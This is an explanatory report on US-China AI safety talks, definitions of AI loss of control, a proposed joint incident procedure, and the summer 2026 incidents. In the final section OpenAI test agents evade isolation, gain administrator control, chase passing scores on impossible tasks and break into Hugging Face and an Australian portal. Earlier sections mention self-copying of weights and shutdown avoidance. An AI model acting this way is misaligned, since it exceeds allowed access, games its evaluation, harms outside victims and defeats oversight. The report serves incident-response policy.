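# US-China talks and common procedures for loss of control over AI systems

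## What loss of control means and what a joint procedure would contain

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. One emergency the channel might be used for is loss of control, when an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and regaining control is difficult or impossible. The concern is mostly with AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software, and can take many actions nobody asked for before anyone notices.

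A channel lets officials talk, but the two governments would also need a joint procedure, meaning a set of steps agreed in advance that covers who warns whom, of what, how fast, and what each side does next. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, urge the two governments to develop their communications now, before a crisis forces them to.

### Where to set the bar

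Experts and legislators define loss of control in very different ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad expert review, uses the term only when AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar. Under the code, humans need only lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if only temporarily. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition of the three. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), it includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, so an office assistant that ignores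 an instruction might qualify. Nothing met the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* when the report was written in February 2026, before the incidents of the summer. The report described early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

A government that waits until recovery is nearly impossible will warn too late to help, but if it reports every disobedient agent, the officials receiving the warnings will soon stop paying attention. Stix and colleagues call the second danger "crying wolf" and address it by sorting cases by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and extremely severe, up to human extinction. A developer can deal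 with most deviations alone, and a warning after strict loss of control would be too late, so a joint procedure is most useful for bounded loss of control and for cases that are heading toward it.

The phrase "the people responsible for it" also matters because, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out, control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. If a thief copies a model and runs it, the thief, not the developer, controls that copy, so calling the developer will not stop it. A company can also lose control of an agent while its government keeps firm control of the country's networks.

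*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) follows earlier work in separating active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competition or because they trust the system's judgement. The passive kind may prove the more serious, but it falls outside any emergency procedure because there is no particular moment at which one duty officer could call another.

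### Faults and attacks that look the same

An administrator who finds an intrusion in a power company's network cannot tell from that alone whether a program has malfunctioned, an AI agent has exceeded its limits, or a foreign intelligence service is using AI to break in.

Experts usually distinguish ordinary faults from loss of control. The international report covers fabricated information and flawed code under reliability, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, and loss of control under its own heading. But the cause of a failure is a poor guide to its category, since Stix and colleagues argue that a pure malfunction could also lead to loss of control, even if the system isn't pursuing a harmful goal. A better test is whether the people responsible can still stop the system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*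 (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "sub-LOC" for near misses in which oversight has weakened but there is still a straightforward way to restore it.

In a deliberate attack, a person chose the target and the AI system is following instructions, so control is intact. The difference is intent, which network logs do not record. This makes it hard to attribute an incident, meaning to find out who or what caused it and whether it was deliberate. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who found it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A government that did order an attack has good reason to claim that an agent acted on its own, so an assurance alone will not be enough and the receiving side will want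 evidence it can check.

Some cases mix intent and accident, as when someone releases an agent on purpose and then cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both intentional and accidental scenarios as loss of control, including a human decision to release a highly autonomous system. A procedure would stall if it first had to settle whether such a case was an attack or an accident.

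Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" in US defence documents can mean an adversary taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon, the theft of information, or a mishap in air combat. A military officer and an AI researcher on the same call might therefore use the term to mean different things, and translation could add to the confusion.

### Three settings

There are real examples of commercial or research agents reaching outside systems. The Straits Times reports that the US company OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Tsinghua CISS, a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a case involving an OpenAI agent and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as a reason for sustained US-China communication. The company normally runs the agent on machines that it owns or rents, so it can end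 the run once it notices the problem, and control is arguably lost only until then. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by the containment they require, and this kind would usually fall into Class 0, where the response disrupts no more than a single data centre. The foreign victim mostly needs to know whose agent it was, what it touched and whether it has stopped.

Loss of control is worse when a system keeps running on computers that its developer does not control. An agent might copy its own trained parameters to another server, which *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lists among the behaviours researchers have already documented. If the developer has published the parameters, the system does not need to escape. Anyone with enough hardware can run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot turn it off. *Strengthening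 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can use and alter open models with little oversight, which makes trouble harder to detect. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a system has escaped but still depends on computers that responders can identify. After that, copies may spread over cloud services and consumer devices, and although each copy is unsophisticated, the whole population is very hard to eradicate. A warning with few details is therefore more useful during that window than a thorough one afterwards.

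The remaining setting is a military system that acts without authorization, such as a drone that opens fire or crosses a boundary. There is no company to contact. The other side will assume the state ordered the act, may have only minutes to respond, and cannot expect to see logs that would reveal how the weapon works. Chatham House lists autonomous military systems among the emergencies in which ready-made tools would let states act quickly. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two governments also agreed in the same round of talks to accelerate work on military crisis communications, so the warning might not travel over the AI channel. With two channels in place, someone has to decide before an incident which one to use.

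### The seven steps

Gruetzemacher divides incident response into detection, verification, containment, neutralization of the threat and recovery, which is close to standard practice in computer security. That sequence suits a single responder, but two rival governments must also warn each other and keep their armed forces out of the incident, so a procedure for them would have seven steps.

1. Detect. This needs monitoring of systems while they run, and a list of signs to watch for. IST offers seven, among them deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and the unauthorized acquisition of resources. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found, detection rested on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.
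2. Judge the case against a threshold. This needs a notification threshold, an agreed test that decides whether a government must report an incident to the other. IST has a warning scale from 0 to 5, but its middle levels depend on how many incidents occur across different deployments, which is of limited help to an official with one case on the desk. Stix and colleagues borrow the line between a deviation and something worse from a US assessment of national-level risks, so it measures harm to the United States.
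3. Warn. This needs a point of contact on each side: a named office, staffed at all hours, that sends and receives warnings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine US bodies with something to contribute on advanced AI and finds that none clearly owns risk-reduction diplomacy with China. Beijing has a parallel problem.
4. Establish the cause. This needs technical evidence that the other side can examine. The answer affects the next step, because Gruetzemacher would meet an accidental runaway with automatic circuit-breakers that reset quickly, and a system that resists its operators with measures that grow more severe and stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone.
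5. Contain. Containment means stopping a system from acting further or spreading, for example by cutting its access to computers, accounts or networks. It needs legal authority over the machines concerned, and some patience: if responders lift the measures before they have neutralized the system, Gruetzemacher warns, they are back where they started.
6. Prevent military escalation. This needs early word to both armed forces that no attack is under way, and notice of drastic containment measures, since a sudden network shutdown can itself look like a preparation for war.
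7. Review afterwards. This needs a shared account of what happened, including the embarrassing parts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes post-incident reviews and investigation reports among its criteria for the capacity to respond to AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) draws attention to a principle in the European code that reporting a serious incident is no admission of wrongdoing, and a similar rule between governments would make candour cheaper.

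In practice the steps would overlap. A useful warning will often go out before anyone knows the cause, so officials must be free to report that they don't know it yet. Steps four and five can also conflict, because responders who cut the power at once may destroy evidence that would have reassured the other government.

### A channel, a duty to warn and a duty to act

The incident channel serves only step three. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) provides for a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes nearly the same sentence from the Chinese side, with "AI" in place of "SI". Neither sentence obliges anyone to use the channel. US Treasury Secretary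 Scott Bessent has since described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His description leaves open which incidents are serious and whether failing to report one would break a commitment. Diplomats would class such a channel as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes rivals' intentions clearer to each other without limiting their weapons or capabilities.

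A duty to warn is a further commitment, under which each government would promise to report every incident above the threshold within a fixed time, including those it would rather keep quiet. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, leans toward such a duty. It proposes a light but formal mechanism for notification and information-sharing, and treats coordinated responses as a separate function. It describes the notification part as relatively achievable.

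A duty to act goes further than a channel or a duty to warn. Suppose an agent from a Californian company is running on rented servers in China. With a channel, Washington can choose to call Beijing. Under a duty to warn, it must call by a deadline. Under a duty to act, Beijing must then respond, for example by cutting the servers off or preserving their logs, and Washington may owe something in return. This promise is the hardest to make, because a government would be letting a rival's message trigger interference with companies on its own soil. A government will also find it hard to promise another country a response that it has not arranged at home. California, New York and the European Union now require reports of AI incidents, but "reporting is not response", as The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* puts it, and no US federal plan covers what happens once a system crosses a dangerous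 capability threshold.

### Why it takes two governments

AI agents work over networks that cross borders, and a published model can run in any country, but a government's authority over companies and servers stops at its own border. A US agency with the right powers can order a company in San Francisco to end a run, or a data centre in Virginia to disconnect a customer. It can't give orders to a data centre in Guizhou, and Chinese regulators face the same limit in the US. Gruetzemacher observes that responding to a system that has established itself abroad will require either coordination or a unilateral violation of another nation's sovereignty. If the US or China acted unilaterally, it would have to break into another nuclear power's computers during a crisis to delete a runaway program, and hope that the other side believed its explanation.

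Not every incident needs the full procedure. If all the computers are in one country, its government can contain the system alone and only needs to warn the other. In other cases two governments may not be enough, because the servers may be in a third country and the victims in a fourth. The case for starting with the US and China is that they are the leading AI powers, and the Center for American Progress argues for that reason that their talks should cover the risk of humans losing control of the most advanced models. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe making a similar argument in Shanghai and Beijing that April, that AI presents risks neither country can manage alone. They went as private experts. Such contacts, which often take place with the governments' knowledge, are called Track II dialogue. At the official level, Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump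 on 19 November 2026 that the two sides should strengthen "communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If he meant "coordination" strictly, it would include containment as well as warning.

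## The official talks from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, American and Chinese officials or leaders discussed AI in at least six rounds of meetings. The commitments both governments published fit into a few sentences. Much of what people believe the two countries agreed to comes from television interviews, press briefings and one government's summary of what its own leader said. So for each meeting, it helps to check who made each claim and whether the other side repeated it.

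### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent people from five government bodies, including the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the internet regulator, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

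The delegations were poorly matched in expertise. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the US sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical AI negotiations. It infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship, much like earlier climate dialogues, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

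As a result, Brookings says, the discussion turned to politics and trade. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected strongly to US restrictions and pressure on their AI industry, including export controls on AI chips. These were old grievances that had little to do with how the two governments would respond if an AI system went out of control.

Each government then published its own account. The US called the talks "candid and constructive", and China called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". They did not issue a joint statement, start a common project or write any rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Geopolitechs is more favorable, and argues that a calm discussion was already a meaningful step in such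 a tense relationship.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that both sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a later summary of the talks, Chinese state television reported the same commitment and a second one, to develop military uses of AI in a prudent and responsible way (卢, 2026, *中美AI “拐点”？*, "A turning point for US-China AI?").

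Geopolitechs reads this as the first time the two countries' leaders confirmed that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself. The understanding is clear and both governments stand behind it, but it covers only one kind of decision. It gives neither side a way to check on the other and does not require either to notify the other if a system misbehaves.

For a while, little further cooperation followed the nuclear understanding (Malay Mail, 2026). Geopolitechs reports that after Trump returned to office, the US government was lukewarm about reviving the dialogue, and negotiators concentrated on chip controls and access to computing power.

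### Beijing, May 2026

By early 2026 several people close to Chinese policymaking were asking for official talks. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the government dialogue. In February, according to the newsletter aisafetychina, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the official People's Daily called AI safety a shared challenge for the two countries.

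On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, so the American position has to be inferred from interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribes. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails and that "we want to have some guardrails", but that it was hard to propose them while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite on CNBC, saying he expected the two sides to set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models".

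Bessent's aim differs from dealing with loss of control. A thief who runs a stolen model is in control of it, and the remedy is better security at the companies. His aim may have been a sensible place to begin, since neither government wants such groups to have these tools, but a protocol of that kind could be complete without covering runaway agents.

Beijing also had motives beyond AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi wanted to extend the truce in the trade war, buy time, and prevent new US tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue would fit that plan even if it produced nothing on AI.

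### New York, September 2026

Expectations for the first working session were low. Before the talks, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the session would be the first of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, with Bessent in the lead.

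Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and again in Washington three days later. China's commerce ministry, quoted in World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話*, called these meetings the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and said the two men held their first AI dialogue within that framework. They also discussed reciprocal tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. The ministry said follow-up work would continue under the trade mechanism.

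After the New York talks, Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a joint "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security, according to El Balad's *البيت الأبيض يعلن عن قرار عاجل بشان العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* says that the officials also discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives no such detail and describes the exchanges in the state news agency's usual terms, as candid, in-depth and constructive.

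A notification mechanism sounds closer to a duty to warn than anything the two governments published afterwards. By the end of the week they had agreed on the phrase "communication channel". The reason for the change isn't clear from the published texts. China may have refused the stronger term, the officials may have run out of time to define it, or Bessent may have meant the same thing by both.

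### Washington, September 2026

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday night, and China published an eight-point list of outcomes on Saturday. The table below compares the AI passages. The American wording comes from the fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), except for the last entry, which comes from a separate foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

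| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Its next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| The channel | They agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They agreed to establish a "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
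| The name | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The American and Chinese texts match on the channel, so neither government can later deny having agreed to one. They differ slightly on the dialogue, which already exists in the American version but is still to be set up in the Chinese version. Both texts refer to a "next" meeting, which suggests that both governments counted the Bessent-He talks as the first.

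The disagreement over the name is mostly vanity, but it could matter in a procedure. Trump wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint notes that China neither confirmed nor denied this, and the ministry's statement does not adopt the term but avoids giving offence. As long as both sides treat the two terms as synonyms, the channel covers the same incidents under either text. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and an official who read "SI incidents" that way would conclude that no existing system could cause one.

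Neither text has a threshold, a named office or a deadline. Berkowitz (2026) noted within hours, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what notice each side would give.

The two leaders described the talks differently. Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents* reports that Trump posted before the summit that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that he claimed China took the same position. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official Chinese account of the talks on 24 September, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, continue the dialogue, prevent misuse of AI together, and keep the technology under human control. It also reports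 Trump as saying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. He may well have said so, but the wording is China's and does not fit easily with his own post.

After the summit, each government explained what it wanted from the dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports Bessent's view that future sessions could address protocols for responding to critical threats, including uncontrollable autonomous agents. This is the closest any official has publicly come to proposing a joint procedure for loss of control, though he raised it only as a possible topic and set no date.

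On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether the new mechanism mostly reflected American thinking. Guo answered that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and was also willing to stay in touch with Washington through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to UDN's *中美AI對話 陸外交部：應堅持發揮聯合國主渠道作用*. He did not reject the mechanism or claim it as China's idea.

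### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had set out the American aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York. He said it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. He also warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the countries.

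Accounts of what followed come from three people, and they describe three different things.

Xinhua reported Xi's call for closer coordination against AI risks and for human control of the technology. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* gives a full version of the sentence, which records Xi's request but not any acceptance by Trump. The sentence does not limit "human control" to weapons or to any other use.

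Trump spoke publicly about AI earlier the same day, in a speech to the APEC leaders. He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". The passages that Daily Sabah and Veja quote do not mention a warning system.

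The third account is Bessent's. On 20 November he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The fullest quotation, in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contains two versions of the agreement. Under the first, humans must take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which would apply to every target and every manoeuvre. Under the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", a requirement armed forces could meet with a single approval at the start of a campaign.

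The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, so a Chinese officer could not look up what his government had promised. This makes it weaker than the Lima understanding, which covers far less but which both governments have acknowledged. The agreement may still be real, since leaders do agree on things orally and Xi's sentence about human control is consistent with Bessent's account.

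Even a written version would still need a definition of "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also complained that few concrete scenarios yet show how an AI error might start or prolong a war. The wording would address loss of control even less well, because a human who approves a drone's mission has been involved even if the drone then does something nobody approved. The other side would need a warning if that happened, and Bessent did not mention one.

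### Where the channel stood after Shenzhen

The best evidence that the channel is operating comes from Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, whom 卢's transcript identifies as head of the Asia Society. He told Chinese state television in early October that he was pleased the channel had been set up, that the two sides had agreed to it in principle in May, and that as far as he knew it had started operating. The programme described a regular, institutionalised channel for emergencies, which goes beyond the September texts.

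Rudd is well connected, but he was passing on what he had heard, and later statements fit his account poorly. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of a channel that the two sides had agreed to establish. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Daily Sabah reported that the leaders were due to work out the details that afternoon, and Veja expected the details over the following days. The accounts could all be true if officials exchanged contacts in October without settling any rules for using the channel. Neither government has confirmed such an exchange in the statements reported up to late November.

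The promised November session is just as hard to trace. Before the summit, VOA expected the talks to take place around or during APEC, and Bessent said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. The reports from Shenzhen describe that meeting but mention no separate delegations or agenda for a session of experts. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met quietly alongside it.

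The reports up to late November also contain no notification threshold, point of contact on either side, or timetable for further work. There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since publishing a telephone number invites hoaxes and an attacker could learn from a published threshold how much damage will go unreported. But AI developers in both countries would need to know at least part of any threshold to report incidents above it. The leaders' next chance to discuss the matter is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expected a fourth meeting between them.

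### Chips, copying and the fear of a trap

The main Chinese worry is that the United States will use safety to hold China back. Li Yan directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, she supports the dialogue and proposes a mechanism for early warning and incident notification. But she also writes, without naming the United States, that a responsible country must not use core technologies to apply pressure or stretch the idea of national security to cut off AI supply chains. She describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody will pause alone for fear of losing the initiative in computing, military AI or industrial standards.

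American officials have given her readers reasons for suspicion. Trump said in May that the US was "leading by a lot" and was going to win. When the leading country proposes limits, the country behind may reasonably ask whether they are meant to keep it there. There is less reason to suspect a duty to warn, since it would not limit either country's progress. Some reason remains, because a good warning includes information rivals would want: what a system can do and how its developer lost control of it.

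Chip controls add a concrete grievance to the suspicion. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Straits Times reports that the most advanced chip China can buy, under licence, is Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese firms have ordered few of them. Bessent attributed the low orders to China's effort to build its own chips.

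Bessent argued that US laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If he is right, giving up export controls for a warning agreement would be a bad trade. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, however, cites Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants Washington to consider loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. Bessent could hardly offer that alone, because the Commerce Department writes the rules. He has acknowledged differences over them with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, though he played these down after Shenzhen.

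In the spring the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal US technology, Malay Mail reported. In a post criticising a policy memo by the US developer Anthropic, Triolo wrote that a strategy of publicly attributing Chinese progress to illicit extraction and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", according to Domino Theory.

The accusation probably does the most damage to the quality of warnings. A government that believes the other side is copying its companies' models will remove technical detail from a warning before sending it, but the recipient needs that detail to recognise the same agent on its own networks. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

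### Regulation, and trade officials in charge

The rationale for Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" is that international rules could slow the US in a race it is winning. That objection may not extend to a channel between two governments, and he agreed to one himself. But Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, or they would have little to share. Trump opposes "anything to control and stifle" the technology, so he may not want to impose even a light reporting requirement.

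China, by contrast, accepts rules but wants the United Nations to be the main forum for them, which the Trump administration has ruled out. Xi called over the summer for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah. A bilateral procedure is about the only kind that both positions allow, and both governments would have to present it as something less than international governance.

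The choice of negotiators creates another difficulty. In Geneva, technical experts faced diplomats. In 2026 the lead officials, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He, were better matched and had easy access to their presidents, but their main business is trade. This has advantages, since they meet often and can put a proposal in front of a leader within days, as they seem to have done in September. But neither is in a position to say which logs would prove that an agent had acted without orders, and the Chinese commerce ministry intends to keep the follow-up inside the trade talks.

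That arrangement ties the AI channel to the trade truce, which runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, either side could suspend the AI work along with everything else, during the kind of crisis in which misreading an incident would be most dangerous. The September texts contain no safeguard against this.

Asia Society argues that cooperation will require matching institutions on both sides that can define risk thresholds, evaluate systems and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It expects a process of at least one to two years rather than a single treaty. Expert bodies would compare technical evaluations, supervised by diplomats and security officials, and narrow confidence-building measures would start with risks both sides already recognise, such as cybersecurity and biological misuse. On that schedule, a procedure for loss of control would come well after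 the present round of summits.

### How much more is attainable

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current US-China relationship can accommodate, VOA reported. He argues that the US is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reason to keep racing and little reason to accept constraints. If one side were hopelessly behind, it might settle for rules that protected it, and if the two were level, they might at least agree to freeze the competition.

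McGuire grants that the talks can help each government understand the risks and can serve as a confidence-building measure. The dispute is over what should come next, and his critics have a fair reply there. His reasoning works well against limits on what each country may build, but less well against warnings, which give up little competitive advantage and also protect the sender. If an American AI agent damages a Chinese power grid, Washington has a strong interest in Beijing knowing quickly that nobody ordered it. On the Chinese side, Tsinghua CISS also worries that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and holds that communication channels matter even while the two countries compete. Teng, a Chinese expert quoted in China Daily, would limit cooperation to shared risks of this kind and calls it "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

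The other reply is that even limited talks get officials into the habit of communicating. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Officials who have shared information about a few past incidents will know whom to call about a new one and will find it easier to believe each other.

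The record since Geneva gives this argument mixed support. The single round of talks in 2024 did not create a habit of meeting. The next working session on AI that either government announced came more than two years later, as part of a trade agenda and with new people in charge on the American side. In 2026 the leaders have met three times and AI has come up each time, so contact has at least become more regular. But presidents and finance officials are not the people who would answer an emergency call. Triolo thinks the channel would probably need its own technical staff, working through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Any habits would have to form among staff like these, and neither government has said who they are.

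## The 2026 incidents and who was told when

In two well-documented cases from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into other organisations' computers while trying to complete tasks the company had given them. Hundreds of agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and another agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI warned both victims directly rather than through a government, and China had no part in either case. But the timing is known, sometimes to the minute, so it is possible to measure how long detection and warning took and to ask what an incident channel would have added.

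### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents look for flaws in software and exploit them. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they got round both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Many of the agents had a task that turned out to be impossible and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

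The first warning signs came weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were leaving each other messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal server they were using, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes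 this as a failure to notice some signals and to act on others.

Agents had regained internet access by 8 July. They first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and that afternoon agents ran their own commands there. Over the next two days they collected passwords and keys, reached several internal computer clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 separate actions, the last on the afternoon of 13 July, according to its forensic timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

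Hugging Face noticed the intrusion early the following week and made it public on Thursday 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system but says the company did not know which model it used. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Each company held half of the evidence, but neither realised this for another three days. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the test, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while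 responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the discovery of these credentials as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### The Australian health portal

The Australian case happened first but became public later. Much of what is known about it comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from these documents.

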